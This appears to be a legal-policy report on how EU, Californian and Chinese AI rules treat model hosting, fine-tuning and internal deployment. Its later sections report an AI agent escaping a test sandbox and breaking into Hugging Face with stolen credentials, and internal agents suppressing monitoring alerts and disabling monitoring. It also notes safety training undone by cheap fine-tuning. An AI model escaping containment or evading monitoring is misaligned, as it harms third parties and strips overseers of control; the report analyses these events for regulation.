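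Losing Western customers would also hurt some labs much more than others. DeepSeek's downloads rose by 960 percent worldwide in the nine months after R1's release, but its market share stayed low in the West. Christakis and Raj cite Microsoft research that put its share at 89 percent in China, 56 percent in Belarus and 43 percent in Russia. They think regulation helped keep its Western share low. That is plausible, but in the West DeepSeek also had to compete with ChatGPT and other established products, and its app remained available in Germany. American developers offer little direct competition in Russia and China.

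MiniMax earns most of its revenue abroad, so it would find it harder to do without foreign markets. By August 2026, DeepSeek was seeking $7.4 billion from investors at a valuation of $74 billion, according to Nolan. Investors putting in that much may expect it to earn money in countries whose regulators it has so far been able to ignore.

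## When does hosting or fine-tuning another company's model make a company responsible for it?

A company that hosts another developer's model without changing it is almost never responsible for the model under the EU AI Act or SB 53. In the EU, a company that changes a model takes on some of a developer's duties only if the change is very large. The European Commission's rough test is whether the change took more than a third as much compute as the original model. In California, it is unclear whether a company that trains the model further must count the original developer's compute as its own. China's Interim Measures apply to whoever offers the service to the public, even if another firm built the model.

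### Hosting unchanged weights

A cloud company that rents out another developer's model is not the model's provider under the AI Act, because it didn't develop the model or have someone else develop it. Also, only the first supply of a model in the EU counts as placing it on the market. If DeepSeek has already published its weights for Europeans to download, a cloud company that later offers the same weights isn't placing the model on the market.

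The host's position is less certain if the developer has kept its model out of the EU. The Commission has a rule for companies that build such a model into an AI system and sell the system there, but it hasn't said what happens if a cloud company offers only the model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) argues that the Act's definitions leave it unclear where a system begins and who has a provider's duties in complicated arrangements like these.

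SB 53 is simpler for most hosts, because a company is a frontier developer under the act only if it has trained or started to train a frontier model, and renting out somebody else's model is not training. The act is less clear for a host that also trains frontier models. The enacted text on AGORA requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys "a new frontier model", and doesn't expressly limit this to the developer's own models. Google offers Anthropic's Claude models on its cloud, so on a literal reading Google might need to publish a report about a new Claude model above the compute threshold. A court would probably reject that reading, since the report covers matters such as the model's intended uses, which the company that trained it decides.

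In China, whether a cloud company is a provider depends on whether it offers the model to the public, regardless of who trained it. The same test applies to a developer that sells API access.

### Building a product on a model

Most companies that use a general-purpose model don't train it at all. They write instructions for it, connect it to their own documents and put it in an app. Under the AI Act, such a company usually has duties for its AI system, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine, but not for the model.

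*Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that sold a platform of chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-4 under its own brand. The company wasn't sure whether this made it a model provider. It concluded that it wasn't one, because it had changed only the prompts and the documents the model could consult, but it kept technical records anyway. Unique AI, a Swiss company that builds AI agents for banks, got a legal opinion and decided that it was only a distributor in most of its deployments. No regulator or court has confirmed either company's conclusion.

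#### When the original developer has excluded the EU

A company can become the provider of a model without changing it. If the original developer has clearly ruled out distribution and use in the EU, but another company builds the model into a system and brings that system to the EU, the Commission treats the second company as the model's provider.

Taking over the provider role in this way could be a heavy burden, since the company would need a summary of the training content and, usually, technical documentation for a model it didn't train. The developer may have published little of this information and has no reason to help a customer that ignored its terms. The Commission's guidelines limit the duties of companies that modify a model, but contain no similar limit for companies that become providers this way. A company could therefore have more to document if it used the model unchanged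 than if it retrained it. It could argue in court that it isn't a provider, because it neither developed the model nor had anyone develop it.

Meta's licences for its Llama models show how hard it is to clearly exclude the EU. For Llama 4 and the Llama 3.2 models that handle images, Meta withholds the licence from people who live in the EU and companies whose main place of business is there. But the restriction doesn't apply to end users of products that contain the models. The licence therefore allows an American company to build Llama 4 into an app and sell it to people in Germany.

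Meta's licence excludes European licensees but doesn't rule out use of the models in Europe, so Meta probably remains the provider when the American company's app reaches Germany. The case is harder if a French company breaks the licence and sells its own app. Meta could argue that it had refused permission for that, while the Commission could answer that Meta had never ruled out use of the model in Europe. Meta released all of these models before August 2025, so its own duties for them don't start until August 2027.

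#### Registration in China

California's SB 53 places no duties on a company merely because it builds a product on someone else's model. But in China, the company that offers an app to the public is the provider of that service, even if another firm's model generates every answer. When Tencent added DeepSeek's R1 to its Yuanbao chatbot in February 2025, Tencent became responsible for the answers R1 generated there, and DeepSeek's duties for its own chatbot didn't change.

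However, the company needs only the lighter local registration, not a full filing, if its app directly calls a filed model through an API or in another way. The CAC counted 105 such registrations in 2024, compared with the total of 955 by October 2026.

For a full filing, the 2024 security requirements call for at least 10,000 blocked keywords and 2,000 test questions, and the company must also assess its training data. The local office reviews the application before it goes to the national CAC. A registration mainly requires the company to identify the filed model and show that its app uses it, and the process ends at the local office. Practice varies between provinces.

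The lighter procedure makes sense because the CAC has already examined the model. That reasoning is weaker if the app maker retrains the model, since retraining may change its abilities and refusals. A company that fine-tunes a filed model will therefore probably need its own filing.

### Changing the model

#### The EU's one-third rule

The AI Act says that people can modify or fine-tune general-purpose models into new ones, but it doesn't say how large the change has to be. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats it as a sign of such a change if the modification used more than a third as much compute as training the original model.

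The threshold is relative because the same change takes more compute on a larger model. If two companies train on the same new data, the one whose model has ten times as many parameters will use roughly ten times as much compute. A fixed threshold could cover only that company, even if both had made much the same change.

If a modifier doesn't know how much compute the original developer used and can't estimate it, it uses a third of one of the Act's general thresholds. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

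The fine-tuning threshold can be much lower for a company that doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so a company that knows this can use about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP to fine-tune it before reaching the threshold. A company that doesn't know V3's training compute would reach the threshold at about 3 percent of that amount. DeepSeek publishes enough for outsiders to estimate the training compute, but many developers of closed models don't.

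A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own change. Its copyright policy and training summary cover only the data it added. A modifier based outside the EU also needs an authorised representative, unless it qualifies for the open-source exception. The duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk, because the Commission presumes that the modified model does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

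Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis of the rule, identifies several questions that the guidelines leave open:

- **Repeated changes.** The guidelines don't say whether a company has to add up several small modifications. Orrick advises companies to keep a running total.
- **Changes below the threshold.** Somebody should presumably update the model's documentation, but the guidelines don't say who. Orrick thinks they imply that the original developer remains responsible, even though it may know nothing about the change.
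- **Release under a new name.** The Commission's general handbook on product rules suggests that a company that sells a modified model under its own name becomes its provider, even after a small change.

Orrick suggests that developers use contracts to make customers report their changes to a model and cover any resulting fines. This could work for a company that licenses a closed model to a few businesses, but it would hardly work for Alibaba, whose Qwen models others have modified more than 100,000 times. An open-source licence also can't contain many such conditions.

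When a company fine-tunes a model through an API, it can also be unclear who has changed the model. A bank might upload its data to OpenAI, which then runs the training and keeps the weights. The Commission says control over the weights may be important in deciding who made the change, which suggests it might be OpenAI. In that case, the one-third rule would not apply, because it covers only downstream companies. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the draft and final guidelines, explains that a developer that trains its own model further is still working on the same model.

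Under this rule, a company that modifies an older model could also have duties before the original developer does, because older models have a later deadline. A company that retrained DeepSeek's R1 in 2026 using more than a third of the original compute could have duties at once, while DeepSeek has until August 2027. Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* warned that people could sue a modifier over a model whose original developer was still protected.

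#### SB 53's fine-tuning clause

Under SB 53, a model's compute total includes "the original training run" and any later fine-tuning or other material changes "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The act has no one-third rule and doesn't specify whether the original run counts if another company carried it out.

On one reading, the original developer's compute counts toward the total for a fine-tuned model. Suppose a lab publishes a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and a hospital chain fine-tunes it with 10^20. The chain's version is above the 10^26 threshold, so the chain would have trained a frontier model and would have a frontier developer's duties, including the heavier ones if its revenue is high enough. Law firms and policy groups often describe the total as cumulative, as in Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* and Orrick's *California’s Transparency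 in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), but neither of these says whose compute the total includes.

On the other reading, a company counts only the compute it used itself. The act's definition of a frontier developer supports this, because it refers to the computing power "the person has used, or intends to use" to train the model. The hospital chain used 10^20 operations, so under this reading it isn't a frontier developer and would become one only if its own training passed 10^26 operations.

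The second reading is probably right about who has duties. The legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and the first reading could turn thousands of ordinary businesses into frontier developers as soon as somebody published a large enough model. Legislators also knew how to cover fine-tuners explicitly. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered a model made by fine-tuning another covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

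But the second reading leaves a gap. One company could train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publish the weights, and another could train it further with 9 × 10^25 of its own. The resulting model would have taken 1.8 × 10^26 operations, yet it would not make either company a frontier developer. A court might treat the two as one developer if they were working together, but it would have less reason to do so if they had never been in contact.

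A court could also combine the two readings by treating the hospital chain's version as a frontier model without treating the chain as a frontier developer. That would mainly affect companies that already qualify as frontier developers. xAI, for example, would have to publish a report if it fine-tuned and released another lab's very large model. *More on SB 53*, by outofcontrol, asks whether the act requires reports on "substantially modified" versions when an unaffiliated company makes the change. The enacted text places the duty on a frontier developer that deploys the new version, so the original developer very likely owes no report about a version that somebody else releases.

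### One model under all three regimes

Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and offers it in the EU. A company in Chicago gets the weights and considers either a light fine-tune using 2 × 10^24 FLOP or a heavy one using 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. It wants to sell the fine-tuned model in France, California and mainland China.

| | Light fine-tuning | Heavy fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used by the Chicago company | 2 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
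| Share of the original compute | About 7 percent | 40 percent |
| EU | Probably not a model provider | Provider of a model with systemic risk |
| SB 53, counting both companies' compute | 3.2 × 10^25, so not covered | 4.2 × 10^25, so not covered |
| SB 53, counting only its own compute | 2 × 10^24, so not covered | 1.2 × 10^25, so not covered |
| China | Provider of the service, probably needs a filing | Same |

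In the EU, the threshold is a third of the original model's training compute of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, or 10^25 FLOP. Only the heavy version passes it. If the company didn't know the original compute and couldn't estimate it, the threshold would fall to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Neither result would change, but a run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, only 17 percent of the original compute, would then pass.

The two readings of SB 53 lead to the same result here because the totals are far below 10^26 operations. They would differ if the original model had taken 9.5 × 10^25 operations to train. Heavy fine-tuning would then bring the total to 1.07 × 10^26, and the Chicago company would be a frontier developer only under the reading that counts the original model's compute.

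In China, the company would be the provider regardless of the amount of compute. The CAC would also expect a completed filing for the original model, and a model from an American lab almost certainly doesn't have one.

### Western companies that use Chinese weights

Companies in the United States and Europe use Chinese models in all of these ways. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company's customer-service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. If Airbnb uses the agent in the EU, it has duties for the agent as an AI system, but nothing Chesky described would make Airbnb the provider of Qwen.

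#### American clouds and DeepSeek

Hosting DeepSeek's R1 did not make Microsoft or Amazon its provider under the EU AI Act, because DeepSeek had already published the weights. Neither California's SB 53 nor China's Interim Measures gave them duties when they hosted it for Western customers.

In April 2025 Microsoft went beyond hosting R1 and published MAI-DS-R1, a version it had trained to answer questions on topics that the original avoided. The training used several hundred thousand examples, which would take far less than a third of the compute used to train R1. The only serious argument for treating Microsoft as the provider is that it released the model under its own name. Even if that argument succeeded, Microsoft would have until August 2027 to comply.

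#### Perplexity's R1 1776

In February 2025, the American AI search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a modified version of DeepSeek's R1. Perplexity used about 40,000 prompts on some 300 censored topics to train the model to answer questions that DeepSeek's version refused or answered with Chinese government positions.

If each training example was about 5,000 tokens long, one pass through the data took around 4 × 10^19 FLOP. The one-third threshold for R1 is about 25,000 times higher. Even the fallback threshold for a company that knew nothing about R1's training would be hundreds of times higher. Perplexity therefore very probably didn't become a model provider in the EU, even though it deliberately changed how the model answered a class of political questions.

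The modified model, R1 1776, would matter more in China, where anyone who offered it to the public would be the provider of that service and would soon break the Measures' content rules. Publishing the weights would not by itself give Perplexity any duties there.

#### Cursor and Kimi

Cursor, a coding tool then made by the San Francisco company Anysphere, is a much stronger case under the EU rule. In March 2026 it launched a coding model, Composer 2. Users found references to Moonshot's Kimi, and Cursor confirmed that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, as eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said the base model accounted for roughly a quarter of the total compute.

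That means Cursor used about three times as much compute as Moonshot, or nine times the one-third threshold. Composer 2.5 followed in May with the same base, but Cursor's own training made up 85 percent of the total compute, according to handyai (2026) in *Model Drop*. Cursor's compute was therefore about 17 times the threshold.

Composer may also be in the EU's top tier. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Moonshot's published figures suggest that Kimi K2.5 took roughly 6 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train, so the original model is probably below the threshold. If Robinson's share is right, Composer 2 took about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP in total and Composer 2.5 about 4 × 10^25, which would put both above it. These estimates are rough because Cursor hasn't said exactly what it counted.

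Composer could well be a general-purpose model even though it was built for coding. The Commission counts code as text, and programming covers a wide range of work. Composer could well have kept much of Kimi's general ability, too. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor started from Kimi's open weights, trained them further on a large set of code and then used reinforcement learning on simulated coding work. Cursor could still argue that Composer falls under the Commission's exemption for models that can do only a narrow set of tasks, since Handyai describes it as a text-only model for coding.

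If Composer is general-purpose and Cursor offers it in the EU, Cursor is very probably its provider. Moonshot remains the provider of Kimi if Kimi is on the EU market. Cursor trained and ran the model on a platform hosted by the American company Fireworks, according to a Moonshot statement quoted by Willison (2026). But Cursor seems to have decided how to change the model, so it is a more natural candidate for the modifier than Fireworks.

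The AI Act could have made the Kimi connection public sooner. In the Commission's template for training summaries, developers are asked to name any general-purpose model they modified, so a complete summary for Composer 2 would have named Kimi without users having to search for clues.

Composer is probably too small to make Cursor a frontier developer under either reading of SB 53. Under Chinese law, Cursor would be the provider if it offered Composer to the public in mainland China, and Moonshot's filing for its own chatbot wouldn't cover Cursor's product.

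### Does the one-third threshold leave too many companies out?

Cursor is unusual. The European Commission accepts that few modifications currently pass the threshold, and says in its published answers that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. It wants most companies to be able to build on existing models without a heavy regulatory burden. A Commission spokesperson pointed out that many European businesses don't develop their own general-purpose models, according to The Stack's *Not sure if youve developed a general purpose AI model or not*. A low threshold could have made many of these businesses model providers just for fine-tuning a model on their own documents.

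Critics object that compute is a poor measure of how much a model has changed. Endal and colleagues argue that some modifications take little compute but greatly affect a model's behaviour and risks, and that downstream companies may struggle to measure the compute at all. In 2023, for instance, researchers undid much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than $0.20. A company that did this to an open-weight model would use far less than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

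The guidelines leave the Commission some room to act, because the one-third compute threshold is only indicative and the underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk. The Commission could therefore treat a company that stripped the safeguards from a very capable model as the model's provider, however little compute it used. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes the test as case-by-case. But the Commission's published answers present the threshold almost as a fixed rule, so a company that fell below it would have good reason to think it would not be treated as the provider.

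The Commission's reasoning also supports leaving smaller changes to the original developer. It says that the developer of a model with systemic risk can't reasonably foresee how modifications above the threshold will change the risk. This implies that the developer should often be able to foresee the effects of smaller ones and prepare for them. For example, the developer can test what happens when someone fine-tunes away the model's refusals before deciding whether to publish the weights. But a lab that ignores the AI Act may not run such tests, and companies that make smaller changes to its models would still have no model duties.

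Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose combining compute with an assessment of whether a modification adds new risks or worsens existing ones. A report from the Commission's Joint Research Centre considers measuring the change directly, by comparing the original and modified models' abilities or their answers to the same questions. Both approaches would catch dangerous changes that use too little compute to meet the compute test. But they would be harder to use, because the company would have to run tests before it knew whether it had any duties, and the Joint Research Centre found it difficult to say how large a difference in behaviour should count.

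A company below the threshold may still have to pay for harm that its changes cause, because the Commission's guidelines don't apply to liability. Hacker and Holweg argue that a company that substantially modifies a model becomes its manufacturer under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. They want the same test to decide who is a new provider and who is a new manufacturer. If courts instead decide that smaller changes are enough to make a company a manufacturer, it could owe compensation for a defective model without having had to document its changes.

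## Do the rules cover models that are never released?

Of the three sets of rules, only California's SB 53 expressly covers models that a developer uses solely inside its own organisation. Large frontier developers must manage the catastrophic risks of such use and send the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments. Under the EU AI Act, a developer's duties for a model generally start when it places the model on the market, and it is unclear when internal deployment counts as doing so. China's Interim Measures don't apply to a model that isn't offered to the public.

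### Why internal models matter

Developers usually run a new model in-house before any customer can use it. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. It also cites METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, which estimated that in early 2026 the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

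Developers use unreleased models for some of their most important work. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) cites a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI wrote about 90 percent of the company's internal code. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has set a goal of building a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. A model that helps design its successor can affect the public even if the developer never releases it.

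Internal models may also have fewer safeguards. Some companies keep "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and staff may let a model run code on company servers or start training runs. Outsiders are less likely to notice a problem, because the model has no customers to complain and independent researchers can't test it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix et al., 2025) acknowledges that little is known about how companies use AI internally, which makes this use harder to govern.

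### When does in-house use count under the EU AI Act?

Article 2(1)(a) of the AI Act covers providers that place an AI system on the market or put one into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". For general-purpose models, it mentions only placing on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

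The difference between a model and a system matters because the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply to models. If the Act covered only the system, a lab that used a coding agent internally would have few duties for it.

Recital 97 makes the position less clear. It contains four relevant statements:

- A provider's duties begin once it places the model on the market.
- If a provider builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.
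- The duties do not "in any case" apply to a model that its developer uses for purely internal processes, as long as these aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.
- Models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations".

The Commission evidently relies on the internal-process exemption when it lists some internal uses among the ways of placing a model on the market. But the recital's exemption for some internal uses doesn't imply that the Act covers all the others, since the developer must still have placed the model on the market somehow.

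#### Arguments for and against

Pistillo's main argument for covering internal models fills this gap. A model can do little inside a company until staff connect it to an interface, files and tools, which makes it part of an AI system. When the company starts using that system itself, it puts the system into service, and under Recital 97 the model then counts as placed on the market. Kwon and Casper think this would bring most internal models in operational use under the Act.

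Pistillo also considers the broader argument that a company places a model on the market just by using it in its own business. He finds this less persuasive, because it would remove most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service. But he points out that if internal general-purpose models were excluded, the Act could, oddly, apply to a company's internal system if it used a weak, specialised model but not if it used a far more capable general one.

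The main argument against coverage is that legislators included "putting into service" for systems but left it out for models. A recital can help explain an article but can't override it. Pistillo accepts this principle elsewhere in his commentary, where he rejects a reading of another recital because it conflicts with the Act's text. He could reply that Recital 97 only explains what "placing on the market" means.

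The recital's words "in any case" also limit his argument, because they suggest that the exemption for purely internal processes applies even when the model is part of a system. If so, the Act would cover an internal model only if its use was essential to a service for others or if it affected people's rights. The Commission takes the same position.

For frontier developers, the outcome may depend on the word "always" in the sentence about systemic risk. Because that sentence comes straight after the exemption, it may mean that developers can't use the exemption for their most capable models. But "relevant obligations" could mean only the duties that would apply anyway. The Commission's published answers don't address this point, and no court appears to have ruled on it.

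The EU AI Act probably covers internal use that directly affects people or customers in the EU. It is much less likely to cover a model that staff use only for research.

#### Which internal uses are likely to count

Elon Musk has written that Grok will process every post and video on X, more than 100 million a day, to choose what each user sees. If X did this for European users with a version of Grok that nobody else could use, the Commission would have a strong case that xAI had placed the model on the EU market. The model would run part of a service for others, and its decisions could affect users' rights.

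It is harder to say whether it would count if a lab used an unreleased model to write code for its chatbot. The lab could argue that the model wasn't essential because its programmers could go back to an older one. Using the model for research on the next one is even further removed from any product that customers use.

Location matters too, because the Act refers to own use "in the Union" and to the EU market. Mistral clearly meets that condition when it uses an internal model in Paris, but OpenAI probably doesn't if it uses one only in San Francisco. If an American lab let staff in Dublin use an internal agent, it would arguably be putting a system into service in the EU. A lab could avoid the question by not using unreleased models in its EU offices.

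Pistillo also considers a lab that runs a research system abroad and sends the results to its European staff. The Act's rule on output used in the EU might then cover the system, but probably not the model.

#### Duties before a planned release

A developer that plans to sell a model in the EU has some duties during development, including notifying the European Commission if the model will pass the systemic-risk threshold. The Commission describes this as a duty to report models "to be placed on the EU market", so it may not apply to a developer that plans to keep a model in-house.

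The Code of Practice's safety chapter also covers work before release. Signatories commit to assessing and reducing systemic risks throughout a model's life, and to continuing its development only if they judge the risks acceptable. They also have to consider a covered model's ability to automate AI research, which the chapter treats as a possible source of systemic risk.

A signatory to the Code owes the AI Office a detailed report on a model only when it places the model on the market. Before then, according to Kwon and Casper, the Office mainly sees the company's general safety framework. It can ask for more, but only if it knows the model exists. The Code also applies only to models that the Act covers, so it doesn't settle whether the Act covers a model that is never released.

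A developer's duties can depend on its plans. If two labs train equally capable models and only one intends to sell its model in Europe, the other may have no duties there. Plans can change, and outsiders can't easily check what a company intended during training.

### What SB 53 requires for internal use

SB 53 doesn't require a transparency report for a model that only the developer's own staff use, because internal use isn't deployment under the act. The act's separate rules for internal use apply only to large frontier developers.

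Under the enacted text on AGORA, a large frontier developer's published safety framework must describe how the company:

- reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a frontier model "or use it extensively internally";
- protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers;
- assesses and manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

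The act doesn't define "extensively". Kwon and Casper note that it could refer to how long staff use the model, how much they use it or how heavily they rely on it. The duty to manage catastrophic risks from internal use doesn't contain the word, so a company can't avoid that duty by saying that only twenty researchers use the model.

Every three months, a large frontier developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the Office in writing, and the act doesn't require the Office to approve the change.

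These summaries give the state information it would otherwise struggle to get, but officials can't easily check them. The developer doesn't have to include its test results, and the act gives the Office no means of verifying what the developer writes. A model can also change a lot in three months. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a model in January, then fine-tunes it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. If the company considers each change minor, the state may learn nothing about them until the next summary.

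The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to see them. From January 2027 the Office must produce a yearly report with anonymised information about critical safety incidents, but the act doesn't require that report to include anything from the summaries. The act also lets officials pass incident and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries.

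Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a summary could reveal trade secrets or weaknesses in a company's security. But it also means the public may never learn whether a developer has submitted a summary.

Smaller frontier developers don't have to write a framework or send summaries, so a small developer that releases nothing has few duties under the act. This could apply to a company such as Safe Superintelligence, a start-up with an office in Palo Alto that said in 2024 that its first product would be a safe superintelligence. It could train a model above the compute threshold long before its revenue was high enough for the heavier duties to apply.

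New York's RAISE Act has almost the same rules on internal use. Its register of large developers will help officials identify the companies it covers, but not the models those companies use internally.

### Chinese labs' internal models

The Interim Measures cover only services for the public, so ByteDance could let thousands of employees use a model much stronger than the one behind Doubao without completing a filing.

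The Measures would probably apply if ByteDance used the model to write news summaries for an app's users, because the company would be offering AI-generated content to the public, even if users could never send the model a request. If ByteDance instead used the model to write training data for Doubao, the company would have to follow the Measures' training data rules for Doubao, but the internal model still wouldn't need its own filing.

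### The July 2026 hack of Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its AI agents had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the agent used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that OpenAI had been testing two models internally, and that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days.

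California's Office of Emergency Services said the hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report, probably because it didn't fit the act's definition of a critical safety incident. An incident has to fit at least one of four descriptions:

| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | Did the hack fit? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, causing death or injury | No known death or injury |
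| A catastrophic risk causes actual harm | No known harm near the act's thresholds of more than 50 people or $1 billion |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or injury | Loss of control, but no known death or injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The last description has an exception for evaluations designed to produce this behaviour. The exception might not apply, because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, not whether they would deceive it. Even then, the incident would fit the description only if the agents were shown to have deceived OpenAI and materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. Officials could reasonably conclude that a break-in at one company didn't materially increase that risk.

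A later discovery may fit the definition better. According to the state's complaint, as Boone describes it, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring. Because these agents were in internal use, OpenAI would find it harder to invoke the exception for evaluations. SB 53 also specifically requires large developers to manage the risk of a model circumventing oversight. Whether OpenAI had to report the discovery would depend on whether the agents used deception and how much they increased the risk.

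EU law may not have required a report of the July hack either. The AI Act excludes testing before a model's release, which would help OpenAI if the models weren't yet on the EU market. But OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, which calls for reports of serious incidents throughout a model's life, including serious cybersecurity breaches. The Code can't create duties for a model outside the Act, so the Commission would have a stronger case for requiring a report if OpenAI was preparing to sell the models in Europe. China's Interim Measures didn't apply, because OpenAI wasn't offering the models to the public there.

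#### Proposals to change SB 53

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom was wrong to veto the broader SB 1047 and then sign the narrower SB 53. SB 1047 would have required developers to adopt a safety protocol before they began training a covered model. It would also have given them 72 hours to report certain incidents, including a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. That description fits the hack more closely. But the incident would also have had to increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could still have disputed that it had to report the hack.

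OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but on 21 August it asked California to strengthen the act. Constantin reports that OpenAI wanted the act to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defined these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

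The proposal would fill a gap in SB 53, which defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A model that will pass that threshold later in training may not count yet, even if it can already hack. But OpenAI's definition closely matches the incident the company had just had. It would leave out, for example, an agent that sabotaged its own developer's safety research, because no other organisation's information would be at risk.

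The legislature had little time to act because its session ended ten days after OpenAI's request. It doesn't appear to have amended SB 53, and WilmerHale mentions no such amendment among the session's main AI laws.

#### The lawsuit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November under the state's public nuisance and unfair competition laws, neither of which requires a company to have released a model. The suit does not rely on SB 53.

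The nuisance claim is that OpenAI endangered critical infrastructure, institutions and the public by developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. The state also accuses the company of misleading the public about safety. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable". He wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from those he considers risky. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

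A public nuisance must affect a community or a considerable number of people, and OpenAI could argue that the hack harmed only a few organisations. The state would have to persuade the court that the continuing danger to others is enough. California courts have accepted broad nuisance claims before. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes when they knew it was dangerous. But courts are much less familiar with claims based on how a company tests its software.

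If the state wins, developers could face liability in California for dangerous internal testing, whatever the model's size and whether or not they planned to release it. But general laws like these mostly help the state respond after something has gone wrong. Unlike SB 53, they don't require companies to tell officials about their internal models beforehand.

### Giving a model only to selected partners

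In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, but did not release it to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations a preview version to find and fix software flaws. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, these included 12 American technology companies, among them Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and another 40 organisations that Anthropic didn't name.

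#### Was this deployment under SB 53?

Anthropic very probably deployed Mythos as SB 53 defines the term, assuming the model was above the compute threshold. Making a model available to a single third party for use counts as deployment under the act, so a developer can't avoid the act's duties by limiting access to a small group.

The act makes an exception if the third party gets access mainly to develop or evaluate the model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) describes Glasswing as a way for organisations to test what Mythos could do before a wider release, which might support applying the exception. But Microsoft's main purpose in using Mythos to find flaws in its own products would be to improve those products. The exception would apply to a laboratory that received the model only to measure its abilities.

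The answer made little practical difference to Anthropic's publication duties because the company published a system card, a long report on a model's abilities and risks, for the Mythos preview. SB 53 lets developers use a system card as their transparency report if it contains the required information. A company that normally published less would have more reason to argue that its partners were only evaluating the model.

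#### Was Mythos on the EU market?

It is less clear whether Anthropic placed Mythos on the EU market in April. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that month that the company's cybersecurity models were not yet available in the EU, according to RTÉ's *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*. But he noted that Anthropic had committed under the Code of Practice to assess and reduce risks.

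The Commission's guidelines could support a different conclusion, since giving even one customer in the EU API access can be enough to place a model on the EU market. If one of the 40 unnamed organisations was in the EU, or if an American partner let engineers in Dublin use Mythos, Anthropic may have supplied the model for use there. Anthropic could avoid this by clearly forbidding partners to use the model in the EU. A partner that used Mythos in Seattle to fix software it sells in Germany wouldn't place the model on the EU market, since Mythos wouldn't be part of the software.

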